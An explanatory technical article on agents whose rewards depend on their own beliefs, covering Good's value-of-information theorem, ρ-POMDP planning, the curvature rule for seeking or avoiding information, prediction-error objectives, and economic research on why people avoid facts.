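# AI agents that care about their own beliefs: curiosity rewards, information seeking and information avoidance

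## What does it mean for an agent to care about its own beliefs?

A belief-dependent objective is a utility or reward function that takes an agent's own beliefs as an input. In most of decision theory, utility depends only on what happens in the world, so agents value information only because it helps them act. But a patient may dread a diagnosis, and engineers may reward a robot for working out where it is. In both cases, what the agent believes matters apart from how it acts on those beliefs. An agent with a belief-dependent objective may therefore avoid information that would help it act, or give up other rewards to learn something it can't use.

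One small decision is enough to introduce the main ideas. A program that manages a water plant must either run a pump for another day or replace it. The pump is sound or faulty, and the program cannot see which. Before choosing, it may run a test that costs nothing and never errs. The payoffs, in arbitrary points, are these:

| | Pump sound (probability 0.8) | Pump faulty (probability 0.2) | Expected payoff |
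|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Replace | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The program's *belief state* is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible states of the world, here 0.8 for sound and 0.2 for faulty. Without the test, its best choice is to run the pump, for an expected 4 points. With the test, it runs a sound pump and replaces a faulty one, for an expected 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 points. The difference of 4.4 points is the *instrumental value of information*, the expected gain from making better choices after learning a fact.

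How much the program learns is a separate quantity, with its own unit. *Entropy* measures how uncertain a probability distribution is:

$$H(b) = -\sum_s b(s)\log_2 b(s)$$

where $b(s)$ is the probability that belief state $b$ gives to state $s$. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a certainty has 0, and the program's belief about the pump has 0.72. *Information gain* measures how far an observation moves the belief. If the test shows a fault, the probability of a fault jumps from 0.2 to 1, a gain of $\log_2(1/0.2)$ = 2.32 bits. If it shows a sound pump, the less surprising result, the gain is 0.32 bits. Weighted by their probabilities, the two average 0.72 bits, which is also the expected fall in entropy. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, write expected information gain in just this way, as the entropy now minus the expected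 entropy after the observation.

A test lowers entropy on average, but a single result can raise it. Suppose the test is a cheap alarm that rings for 90% of faulty pumps and 10% of sound ones. If it rings, the probability of a fault rises to 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69, and the entropy rises from 0.72 to 0.89 bits, so the program is less sure than before even though it has learned something. Averaged over ringing and silence, entropy still falls by about 0.36 bits, and the alarm is still worth 3.3 points.

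### Why free facts never hurt an ordinary agent

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a three-page proof that the program should always take the test. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes the puzzle behind it. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence if each probability is correct relative to its own evidence. Good answered that acting on more evidence leads to better outcomes in expectation.

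After the test, the agent can still take the action it would have chosen without it. So for each possible result, the agent can do at least as well as by sticking to that action, and sometimes better. The same is therefore true on average across the results. A misleading result may still lead the agent to make a worse choice than it otherwise would have, but the agent cannot expect this in advance.

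In symbols, let the test have possible results $E_1, E_2, \ldots$ and let $u(a,s)$ be the utility of action $a$ in state $s$. Then

$$\sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)\mid E_k] \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_k P(E_k)\,\mathbb{E}[u(a,s)\mid E_k] \;=\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)]$$

The left side is the expectation of a maximum, because the agent sees the result and then picks the best action. The right side is the maximum of an expectation, because the agent picks a single action to use whatever the result is. For the pump, the left side is 8.4 and the right side is 4.

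Good's theorem had several precursors. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, left a proof in a short note that was published sixty years later as Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. Torsell finds a close forerunner in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and the statistician L. J. Savage proved a version in 1954. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result beyond error-free tests to agents whose evidence is itself uncertain, such as a glimpse of a dial in poor light.

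The theorem guarantees only that a free fact does no harm. A fact has positive instrumental value when it might change the choice. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2019) shows that information is worth nothing if and only if some action that is best now will remain best whatever the agent learns. Running the pump is best as long as the probability of a fault stays below about 0.27. A sensor that could move the probability from 0.2 to either 0.15 or 0.25 would therefore yield about 0.01 bits of information but have no value. So even a wholly conventional agent can gain information that does not raise its expected payoff.

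The most important assumption here is that utility, $u(a,s)$, depends only on the action and the state of the world, not on the agent's beliefs. Running a sound pump yields 10 points whether the program is 80% sure the pump is sound or certain of it. If we replace $u(a,s)$ with $u(a,s,b)$, where $b$ is the belief the agent holds when it acts, the proof fails at its first step. After the test, the agent can still take the action it would have taken anyway, but no longer with its old belief, so the same action may be worth less. In a footnote to *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth acknowledges that information itself can make someone feel bad, but sets this case aside to concentrate on instrumental value.

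### Three kinds of agent

Machine-learning researchers usually encounter belief-dependent objectives in *reinforcement learning*, a family of methods for training an agent to make a sequence of decisions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a loop in which the agent acts on an environment, receives an observation, updates its internal state and acts again. A *policy* is the rule that chooses an action based on the agent's internal state. A *reward function* scores each step, and the agent's goal is a policy with the highest expected total reward. Researchers often multiply a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1 now.

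When an agent can observe only part of its environment, as with the pump, the standard model is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. The agent cannot see the true state, so it keeps a belief state, updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation, and uses it to choose actions. Every competent agent in a POMDP therefore uses beliefs, but whether it cares about them depends on its reward.

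An *outcome-paid* agent earns its reward from the world. If the reward for action $a$ in state $s$ is $r(s,a)$, its expected reward at belief $b$ is

$$\rho(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,r(s,a)$$

In this formula, beliefs are only weights for estimating how things are going. Molloy (2026), in *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions*, puts the dividing line at linearity. Ordinary POMDP rewards are linear in the belief, while a wider class of models, called ρ-POMDPs, allows any function of it. This is a good dividing line because, under honest updating, possible later beliefs average out to the present belief. The pump test, for example, will move the program's fault probability from 0.2 to 1 one time in five and to 0 otherwise, which still averages 0.2. For a fixed action, then, a linear reward has the same expected value with or without the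 test. Rewards on states alone therefore could not express the goal of reducing uncertainty, so Araya, Buffet and colleagues (2010), in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, needed a new model for tasks with that stated goal.

A *belief-rewarded* agent receives a reward that depends on the belief it holds. In one of Molloy's examples, the reward is the absolute difference between the belief and a uniform distribution, summed over the states. For the pump, that gives 0 at fifty-fifty, 0.6 at the program's present belief and 1 at certainty. Designers of sensing systems want this sort of reward, while designers of covert or privacy-preserving controllers want its negative, to keep uncertainty high. The reward need not be smooth. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) includes one that is 1 whenever the agent's highest probability for a visitor's location passes a threshold,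 and 0 otherwise.

A *learning-paid* agent earns its reward from a change in belief. The general form in *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* is $\rho(b,a,b')$, a reward for moving from belief $b$ to belief $b'$ after action $a$, and information gain is the obvious choice for $\rho$. This agent is easy to confuse with the belief-paid one because both may run the pump test eagerly, but their rewards differ afterwards. An agent rewarded at every step for being certain keeps earning reward for as long as it stays certain, while an agent rewarded for information gain earns nothing more until it finds something else to learn. The second agent therefore has a reason to prefer places where there is always more to learn. Many curiosity rewards in machine learning are of this kind.

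In the water plant example, an agent rewarded for its beliefs acts differently from one rewarded only for outcomes once enough points are at stake. Suppose the plant has no spare pumps, so the program can only run the one it has. Testing the pump can no longer improve the outcome, so a program rewarded only for outcomes won't give up even a hundredth of a point for the test. If the program also gets a 5-point bonus for being more than 90% sure of the pump's condition when it acts, it will give up as much as 5 points for the test, even though the result can't change what it does.

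If the spare pump is restored and the bonus becomes a penalty of 5 points, as the designer of a privacy-preserving controller might choose, testing yields 8.4 − 5 = 3.4, while running the pump untested still yields 4. The program therefore maximises expected utility by refusing a free, perfect and relevant test. Good's proof is still correct, but this program doesn't meet its conditions. Whether a reward produces information seeking or avoidance depends on its curvature in a fairly simple way.

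Real systems usually mix the types. *Measurement Simplification in ρ-POMDP with Performance Guarantees* (2023) writes the general reward as the sum of an expected reward from states and a belief-dependent part, such as entropy or information gain. Reinforcement-learning researchers draw a similar line between *extrinsic* reward, which comes from the task, and *intrinsic* reward, which a designer computes from the agent's own learning or predictions. Cooper and Velasquez study agents that may make several observations before choosing a final action, and they add expected information gain, measured in natural-log units, to the ordinary payoff. In the pump example, their formula gives the perfect test a bonus of 0.5 on top of its 4.4 points, so the program would give up as many as 4.9 points for a test that improves its decisions by 4.4. The excess is modest here, but its relative size depends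 on the units of the payoffs. If every entry in the table were multiplied by 100, the bonus would hardly matter, but if every entry were divided by 100, it would far outweigh the test's value for decisions about the pump.

### Other reasons to refuse a free fact

An agent that declines free information does not necessarily care about its beliefs. Good's argument has other premises, and each one can fail separately.

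The agent may doubt its own reasoning. Good assumed that the agent is certain it will *conditionalize*, meaning that its new probabilities will equal its old ones conditional on what it learned. Neth drops that certainty. Ann may bet on the second toss of a coin of unknown bias, and she may see the first toss before she decides. If it lands heads, the right probability for a second head is 2/3, and a bet that wins or loses $1 is then worth 1/3 of a dollar. But Ann thinks there is some probability ε that she will overreact, become 90% sure of heads, and take a bet that wins $2 or loses $10. By her present lights that bet is worth −$2. Looking at the first toss is therefore worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is negative once ε exceeds 1/7, so she does better not to look. (At exactly 90% the two bets tie, so strictly Ann has to fear slightly more overconfidence than that.)

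Ann's suspicion that she might make the mistake is enough, even if she never makes it. Neth thinks the same worry explains some refusals of medical tests, but grants that there is no conclusive argument for this over rival explanations. Neth also notes that AI agents, like people, can malfunction.

Risk-avoidant agents give up a different premise, the maximising of expected utility. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, work with a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which an agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement at less than its full probability. One version squares the probabilities. Give such an agent one of 100 lottery tickets and two options:

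- a sure $1,000
- a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 on the rest

The agent values the gamble at 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000 = $990, so it prefers the sure thing. Suppose it could learn, for free, whether its ticket is among the first eleven. If it is, the gamble offers a 10/11 chance of $2,000, which the agent values at about $1,653, so it will switch to the gamble. If it is not, both options pay $1,000. Accepting the information therefore amounts to accepting the gamble, so the agent would rather not know. Campbell-Moore and Salow also argue that a risk-avoidant agent that cares only about the accuracy of its beliefs may still be right to avoid evidence. That agent does care about its beliefs, but it avoids evidence because of its attitude to risk.

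Agents without exact probabilities can also end up paying to avoid free data. Neth quotes the statisticians and philosophers Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, who wrote in 2008 that Bayesian decision theory with a single, well-behaved prior probability distribution was the only theory of rational choice they knew of that never lets an agent do this. They left open whether this result counts in favour of the theory or whether it is too much to demand that agents never pay to avoid free data. Neth answers that it is too much, since even Bayesian agents fail to meet the demand once they doubt their own updating.

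Knowing more can also hurt an agent if other people find out and react. A plant that wants to sell its pump may get an average price while nobody knows the pump's condition. Once buyers learn that the seller has tested it, they take the offer to sell as a bad sign, and the price drops. If the plant tested the pump in secret, the price would not drop.

In principle, one experiment can distinguish most of these cases from a stake in belief. It removes every later choice, the agent's own and everyone else's, and offers the fact again. With no bet to place, Ann loses nothing by watching the coin. The lottery player who holds only the sure $1,000 has no reason to avoid hearing about the ticket, and a seller with no buyers can test the pump in public. The program that is penalized for certainty will still refuse the fact, because learning it would still bring the penalty.

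## When does such an agent seek facts, and when does it avoid them?

If an agent updates by Bayes' rule, the shape of its belief reward, plotted against probability, determines whether it seeks or avoids a fact. This rule covers both the pump program that pays for a test it can't use and the one that refuses a free test it could use.

### The curvature rule

Let $p$ be the agent's probability that something is true, say that the pump is sound, and let $f(p)$ be what the agent gains from holding that belief. A test gives result $E_k$ with probability $q_k$, and that result moves the belief to $p_k$. By the law of total probability, the possible later beliefs average out to the present one, as they did for the pump:

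$$\sum_k q_k\,p_k = \sum_k P(E_k)\,P(\text{sound}\mid E_k) = P(\text{sound}) = p$$

Statisticians call this the *martingale property*. An agent can be certain that a test will change its belief, but it cannot expect the test to raise its probability on average, because if it did, it should have raised that probability already.

The reward from the belief need not average out in the same way. Without the test it is $f(p)$, and with the test its expected value is $\sum_k q_k f(p_k)$. Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives the sign of the difference. If $f$ is convex, the test raises the expected reward or leaves it alone. If $f$ is concave, the test lowers it or leaves it alone. If $f$ is linear, nothing changes. Here are three belief rewards for an agent with a prior of 0.5 and a test that never errs:

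| Belief reward | Before the test | After good news | After bad news | Expected after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{p}$ (concave) | 0.707 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $p$ (linear) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $p^2$ (convex) | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

All three agents face the same two results with the same odds, but they differ in how much they have to lose. The agent with the square root values a 50% chance of the good result at 0.707, so good news adds only 0.293, while bad news takes away 0.707. The agent with the square values the same chance at only 0.25, so good news adds 0.75.

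Chen (2024), in *Information Greenhouse*, states the same rule for patients whose feelings depend on their chance of staying healthy. A patient avoids information if the feeling is concave in that chance, seeks it if the feeling is convex, and is neutral if the feeling is linear. An agent with linear feelings still enjoys being hopeful, but its expected enjoyment is the same however much it learns. *Dynamic Information Design with Diminishing Sensitivity Over News* (2019) points out that this follows from the martingale property, which means that the agent's expected future belief equals its current belief.

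What could bend the curve one way or the other? Caplin (2011), in *From Psychological to Perceptual Expected Utility Theory*, a lecture on work begun with John Leahy, gives one answer. Take a disease that may or may not appear in ten years, with $p$ the probability that it won't. Let optimism be worth $\alpha$ per unit of probability if the future turns out well, and $\beta$ if it turns out badly. The expected reward is then

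$$K(p) = (\alpha-\beta)\,p^2 + (1-\alpha+\beta)\,p$$

which is convex if $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$ and concave if it is smaller. Better information moves optimism from the futures where it was mistaken to the futures where it was justified. A person who most values hope in the bad futures, as a comfort while it lasts, loses by the exchange.

In Caplin's formula, a signal that is equally likely to raise or lower $p$ by $\delta$ changes the expected reward by $(\alpha-\beta)\delta^2$. If a signal moves the belief five times as far, a concave agent loses 25 times as much expected reward, so it may accept a weak signal but avoid a strong one.

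Some belief rewards are neither convex nor concave, so the same reward function can make an agent seek information or avoid it, depending on its current belief and the test available. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* includes a reward for being sure enough of a visitor's location. Suppose there are two rooms and the threshold is 0.9. If the agent gives each room a probability of 0.5, it gains from any test that could take it past 0.9. Once it gives one room a probability of 0.92, it already has the reward. A perfect test would then leave it no worse off, but a weaker test that could move that probability to 0.99 or 0.85 with equal odds would halve its expected reward, so the agent would avoid it.

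The rule also assumes that the agent's reward at each moment depends only on its belief at that moment. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2020), in *Random Evolving Lotteries and Intrinsic Preference for Information*, drop this assumption and let an agent care about the whole course of its beliefs. They prove that an agent always prefers more information only if its reward at each moment is convex and it adds up those rewards. Suppose an agent with the reward $p^2$ has two moments, and its overall score is 0.6 times the lower reward plus 0.4 times the average reward. If its belief stays at 0.5 throughout, it scores 0.25. If it learns the truth before the second moment, it scores 0.40 after good news and 0.05 after bad, or 0.225 on average. It therefore prefers not to learn the truth, even though its reward is convex at each moment.

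### When the fact is also useful

Most facts worth arguing over have some practical use. Let $g$ be the instrumental value of the test and let $w$ be the weight of the belief reward, in the same units. The agent takes a free test if

$$g \;\ge\; w\Big[f(p) - \sum_k q_k f(p_k)\Big]$$

With the square root and a prior of 0.5, the bracket is 0.707 − 0.5 = 0.207, so the agent declines the test whenever $g$ is below $0.207w$. If $w$ is 10 points, it turns down a test worth 2 points but takes one worth 2.1. With $p^2$, the bracket is −0.25, and the agent would give up as many as $g + 0.25w$ points for the test. Designers can set $w$. For example, the planner in *No Compromise in Solution Quality* (2023) has an adjustable weight on its information term.

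So an agent refuses a useful fact only when its stake in the belief outweighs the fact's practical value. This happens less easily than the table above might suggest. Suppose the pump program gets a reward of $w\sqrt{p}$ for believing its pump sound. At its prior of 0.8, the perfect test lowers its expected belief reward by $0.094w$ and adds 4.4 points through better decisions. The program refuses the test only if $w$ is more than about 47 points, which is larger than the 30-point gap between the best and worst outcomes in its payoff table. But when a fact cannot change the choice, $g$ is zero and any positive $w$ is enough to make the program refuse it. A slight stake in belief will therefore first affect how an agent treats facts of no practical importance.

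The prior matters as well. For a perfect test and the square-root reward, the bracket equals $\sqrt{p} - p$:

| Prior probability of the good state | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses if $g$ is below | 0.090$w$ | 0.250$w$ | 0.207$w$ | 0.094$w$ | 0.005$w$ |

An agent that is nearly sure of good news has almost nothing to lose by taking the test, but one that is nearly sure of bad news has more to lose because this reward places a high value on even a small chance of good news. The agent therefore requires 18 times as much practical value from the test when its probability of good news is 0.01 as when it is 0.99.

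Adding $g$ to the belief term treats use and comfort as separate, and in some cases they aren't. In Chen's model, a free and perfect test shows whether a patient is sick, and a sick patient can then choose treatment. The patient's feeling $\varphi$ depends on the chance of ending up healthy, with any later treatment already taken into account. If $\alpha$ is the probability of not being sick, $u$ a sick patient's chance of health without treatment, and $x$ the chance with treatment minus the cost of treatment, a patient who would accept treatment takes the test when

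$$\alpha\,\varphi(1) + (1-\alpha)\,\varphi(x) \;\ge\; \varphi\big(\alpha + (1-\alpha)u\big)$$

If $\varphi$ is the square root, $\alpha$ = 0.5 and $u$ = 0.2, refusing the test is worth $\sqrt{0.6}$, or 0.775, and the patient accepts only if $x$ is above 0.302. The patient therefore narrowly refuses when treatment would raise a sick patient's net chance from 0.20 to 0.30, although it would add 5 percentage points to the patient's overall prospects. If treatment would raise that chance to 0.7, the patient readily accepts. Good treatment improves the patient's health and also makes the diagnosis less frightening to hear. The purely additive formula leaves out the second effect, so it overstates avoidance where an effective remedy exists.

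A grim outlook can also encourage or discourage testing. If $u$ falls to zero, treatment can add more, but the bad result is worse to face. In the example, a patient offered a treatment with $x$ = 0.25 refuses the test when $u$ is 0.2 and accepts it when $u$ is zero. With $x$ = 0.15, the patient refuses even at zero. Chen calls patients who take the test under the worst outlook "fear-reactive" and those who refuse it "fear-avoidant".

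### Planning with a stake in belief

An agent that acts many times has to consider what each observation will do to its later beliefs, and to its rewards for them. The ρ-POMDP of Araya and colleagues, with its belief-dependent reward $\rho(b,a)$, is a model for planning of this kind. The value of a belief with $n$ steps to go is

$$V_n(b) = \max_a\Big[\rho(b,a) + \gamma\sum_o \Pr(o\mid a,b)\,V_{n-1}(b^{a,o})\Big]$$

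where $b^{a,o}$ is the belief after action $a$ and observation $o$. Their main example of a reward is negative entropy, shifted so that total ignorance earns zero: $\rho(b) = \log_2|S| + \sum_s b(s)\log_2 b(s)$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. For the pump, that gives 0 bits at fifty-fifty, 0.28 at the program's prior and 1 at certainty.

Araya and colleagues defend rewarding an agent for information itself, against the objection that information is always a means and a well-posed problem should include the decision it serves. They point out that designers sometimes separate gathering information from acting on it, because nobody knows in advance what a surveillance system will find or how people will want to respond. They add that an agent can learn where a hidden object is without ever seeing it, by ruling out every other place. A reward that depends only on the current state and action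 cannot reflect that success.

Their central theorem is that if $\rho$ is convex, the value function is convex at every horizon. The proof is by induction, starting from $V_0 = 0$, which is convex. Suppose $V_{n-1}$ is convex. By Bayes' rule, the updated belief is a linear function of $b$ divided by the probability of the observation. The value equation multiplies the value of the updated belief by that same probability, which cancels the division and leaves a convex function of $b$. Sums and maxima of convex functions are convex, so $V_n$ is convex too.

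When the reward is linear or convex in the agent's belief, the curvature rule applied to $V$ implies that a free observation never lowers the expected total reward. The linear case extends Good's theorem to many steps. With a convex reward, the agent has reason to seek information both for its direct effect on the reward and for its use in choosing actions. With a concave reward, the direct effect favors avoiding information even when it would help the agent choose actions, and $V$ may be convex around some beliefs and concave around others.

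Convexity also makes planning easier to compute. The space of beliefs is continuous, so a program can't store a value for every belief. But a convex function never falls below its tangent planes, so a program can compute these planes at a limited set of beliefs and use the highest one as its estimate everywhere else. Each plane gives a lower bound, and adding more planes can only tighten the estimate. Negative entropy is harder to approximate this way because its slope becomes infinite near certainty, but Araya and colleagues prove that the error still shrinks to zero as the sampled beliefs become denser. *Convex Is Back* (2025) builds a deep-learning planner around convexity.

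*Exploiting Submodular Value Functions for Scaling Up Active Perception* (Satsangi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2020) compares two designs for systems that choose which cameras to switch on. The first rewards the agent's belief directly, with a convex function made of flat pieces. The second is an ordinary POMDP in which the agent also predicts the hidden state at each step and earns a reward that depends on whether it is right. The paper proves that either design can be converted into the other with exactly the same values. For example, with two states, if the designer approximates negative entropy by its tangents at probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, the equivalent predicting agent loses roughly 0.35 points for a correct prediction and 1.2 for a wrong one.

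Information seeking is weak evidence that an agent cares about its beliefs, because an agent that cares only about outcomes can imitate any convex stake arbitrarily closely if it has suitable extra bets to win. It cannot imitate a concave stake this way, since the value of choosing the best bet is always convex. Refusing a free fact is therefore stronger evidence about an agent's objective than any amount of curiosity, provided the other explanations (self-doubt, aversion to risk, onlookers) do not apply.

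Assuming convexity excludes the agents most likely to avoid facts. Molloy notes that most rewards that peak at the greatest uncertainty are concave, so planners that rely on convexity are of little help for covert or privacy-preserving control. Molloy instead uses a limit on how fast the value can change with the belief. Over an endless future, earlier results gave a finite limit only for discount factors below 0.5, which shrink a reward ten steps away to less than a thousandth of its size. Molloy's limit is finite for every discount factor below 1. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* simulates possible futures instead of assuming convexity, so it can handle mixed goals, such as a home-monitoring system that must learn some things about its residents while staying ignorant of others.

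### When beliefs do not average out

The curvature rule depends on the martingale property, and real systems can violate it. Write $\bar p$ for the average belief after a test. The change in expected belief reward then splits into two parts:

$$\sum_k q_k f(p_k) - f(p) = \underbrace{\big[f(\bar p) - f(p)\big]}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{\Big[\sum_k q_k f(p_k) - f(\bar p)\Big]}_{\text{curvature}}$$

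For a Bayesian agent the drift is zero. An agent that overreacts to good news might start with a belief of 0.6 and, after a test, move to 0.5 or 0.9 with equal probability. Its average belief rises to 0.7, and its expected reward, the square root of its belief, rises from 0.775 to 0.828. It therefore gains from the test even though its reward is concave.

Language models drift in a similar way. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had models such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 reason about forecasting questions, contested opinions and whether submitted papers would be accepted. A second model scored how strongly each text favoured a conclusion at the start and at the end. If the models were Bayesian, the starting belief would not predict the direction of the change, but it often did. Models tended to move further towards the conclusion they already favoured, and on forecasting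 questions this entrenchment went with lower accuracy. The scores measure what the models wrote, which may differ from whatever probabilities guide their choices.

*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a milder problem by reading probabilities directly from the model. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view. It received no new evidence, so its average probabilities should not have changed, but they drifted for about the first five answers before settling. Showing the model five independently drawn answers beforehand removed most of the drift. The martingale property requires stable averages, but stable averages do not prove that it holds, and rereading one's own answers is a much easier test than weighing new evidence. Together the two studies suggest that curvature alone will not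 predict how a fact will change a language model's beliefs or any reward based on them.

### A second route: expected disappointment

Drift alone, without any curvature, might make the agent proposed in *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) avoid facts. The paper suggests that an agent choosing its own goals should pick those likely to turn out better than it predicts. Such an agent loses interest in a goal once it has learned what the goal is worth, whereas one that simply maximised reward would return to the nearest easy goal forever.

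The proposal builds on a standard learning signal. Let $V(s)$ be the true expected discounted reward from state $s$, and $\hat V(s)$ the agent's estimate of it. At each step the agent compares what it receives, plus what it now expects, with what it expected before:

$$\delta_t = R(s_t) + \gamma\hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

This is the *reward prediction error*, positive when things go better than expected. Gershman's agent maximises the expected discounted sum of these errors. Written out, the sum is

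$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\delta_t = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t) + \big[\gamma\hat V(s_1) - \hat V(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\hat V(s_2) - \gamma\hat V(s_1)\big] + \cdots$$

Each intermediate estimate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all of them cancel except the first. Taking expectations leaves

$$U(s_0) = V(s_0) - \hat V(s_0)$$

or true value minus estimated value. The derivation requires that the estimates stay bounded, so that the last term fades away, and that the agent does not revise them while the sum is running.

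Suppose a reward of 1 lies two steps away and γ is 0.9, so the true value at the start is 0.81. Two agents both estimate the value correctly at the goal and as 0.7 at the halfway point. The pessimistic agent estimates 0.5 at the start. Its temporal-difference errors are 0.13, 0.2 and 0, and their discounted sum is 0.13 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.31, which equals the true starting value minus its estimate, 0.81 − 0.5. The optimistic agent estimates 0.95 at the start, so its first error is −0.32 and the sum is −0.14, or 0.81 − 0.95.

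Gershman predicts that agents avoid information where their estimates are too high, because it might lower them, and seek it where their estimates are too low. The second prediction would explain a finding about pigeons. In a 1974 experiment, pigeons chose an option that gave food half as often as the alternative, provided that coloured lights signalled in advance whether food was coming. When the lights carried no information, the pigeons strongly preferred the option that always gave food. Gershman suggests that a delay before the food makes the birds underestimate its value, so that learning more is, on average, a pleasant surprise. This is still a hypothesis, because the experiment did not measure the birds' estimates.

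The prediction does not follow from the formula as it stands. Gershman also observes that with $\hat V$ frozen, maximising $U$ is the same as maximising $V$, because the agent subtracts the same constant whatever it does. The bias therefore cannot affect whether the agent chooses to look at a fact. Suppose the optimistic agent can either check a map, for a true value of 0.81, or walk without checking it, for 0.70. Its scores are −0.14 and −0.25, so it checks the map. If the map were useless, the two scores would be equal and the agent would be indifferent, so it would still have no reason to avoid the map.

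Avoidance becomes possible if the agent can stop before reality catches up with it. If the sum ends after $T$ steps, one more estimate survives:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\delta_t = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t R(s_t) + \gamma^T\hat V(s_T) - \hat V(s_0)$$

The agent now gets credit for whatever estimate it still holds at the end. Suppose scoring stops just after it decides whether to look, and ignore discounting for that single step. Looking at an accurate but useless report lowers its estimate from 0.95 to 0.81, so it scores −0.14, compared with 0 for not looking. A report that raised the true value by $g$ would score $g$ − 0.14, so the agent would refuse any report worth less than 0.14. Avoidance can also arise when the agent chooses among goals that have separate estimates, since a goal it overrates by 0.14 then loses to one it values correctly. But in that case the agent avoids the whole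 goal, whether or not pursuing it would teach the agent anything.

Even then, the agent has to know which way the report will move its estimate. Those scores use the true value, 0.81, which the agent does not have. If 0.95 is its honest expectation, the martingale property applies: the agent expects the report to leave its estimate at 0.95 on average, and the useless report has an expected score of 0. To expect −0.14, it must already suspect that 0.95 is too high. A coherent agent with that suspicion would lower its estimate at once, and would then have no overestimate to protect. Ann, in the coin example, could go on doubting without contradiction because she doubted her future reasoning, not her present estimate.

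An agent made of separate parts can get around this, because one part can predict another's errors without correcting them. *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* (Griesbach and D'Eramo, 2025) describes roughly this kind of system. One network estimates the value of actions, and a second learns where the first will make large errors. The second network counts errors of either sign, so it would steer the agent towards overestimates as readily as underestimates. In the example above, the absolute errors add up to 0.50 for the optimistic agent and 0.31 for the pessimistic one. If the second network kept the signs, as Gershman recommends, it could learn that a certain kind of report tends to bring disappointment and steer the agent away from it, even if no part of the system represented the thought "my estimate is too high".

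So whatever controls the agent's choices must reflect past disappointments, even if the agent does not explicitly suspect its bias. Biased estimates are common, but bias alone does not make an agent avoid evidence. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) reports that, in tests on four simulated walking robots, estimates shifted from too low to too high as one setting changed. Whether such a robot would avoid evidence depends on whether some part of it has learned to anticipate the error, and on how quickly the estimate itself improves. If that part and the estimate learn from the same disappointments at the same speed, the overestimate disappears along with the reason to avoid the report. If the part that anticipates the error learns faster, the agent may stop looking while its estimate is still too high, and without new reports the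 estimate will stay too high.

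## What does research on people say about avoiding facts?

People sometimes refuse free facts that would help them, and economists first put beliefs into utility functions partly to explain why. *Can Anticipatory Feelings Explain Anomalous Choices of Information Sources?* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2004) traces this approach to a 1982 paper by Akerlof and Dickens, who argued that people pick sources likely to confirm the beliefs they want to hold. Later economists have disagreed about whether people feel good or bad because of how likely a belief makes a good outcome seem, how much the belief has just changed, or how much attention they pay to it. Each answer predicts a different pattern of avoidance.

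### Feelings about prospects and feelings about news

Caplin and Leahy (2001), in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, start from *anticipatory utility*, the pleasure or distress a person feels now because of what they expect to happen later. This utility depends on the level of belief, meaning how likely the good and bad outcomes look at the moment. The curvature rule then determines whether the person wants a fact. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017), in their review *Information Avoidance*, apply the idea to medicine. A patient who tests positive keeps worrying, now about how the disease will progress. They also describe a model by the economist Botond Kőszegi in which patients are less likely to seek a diagnosis for more serious conditions, but have no reason to avoid one for a condition that doctors can cure completely.

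Caplin and Leahy show that anticipation can also make a person's plans inconsistent over time. A patient might refuse a test in January because a bad result would spoil the year, but want the same test in December, when little of the year is left.

In Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin's 2009 model, people react to changes in belief, and bad news affects them more than good news of the same size. In *Additive-Belief-Based Preferences* (2019), Dillenberger and Raymond fit this model and Caplin and Leahy's into one formula. When news moves a belief from $p$ to $p_k$, the person receives utility $\nu(p, p_k)$, which depends only on the new belief in Caplin and Leahy's model and is a gain or loss relative to the old belief in Kőszegi and Rabin's.

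Suppose a job applicant has a 50% chance of success, and each percentage point of bad news counts twice as much as a point of good news. If the applicant hears the decision all at once, the expected feeling is half of 50 minus half of 100, or −25. Now suppose a hint comes first and moves the chance to 75% or 25%. The expected feeling is −12.5 from the hint and −18.75 from the final decision, for a total of −31.25, so the applicant would rather avoid the hint and wait for the decision. Dillenberger and Raymond prove that people can have this general preference for hearing everything at once only if they care about changes in their beliefs, not just the level.

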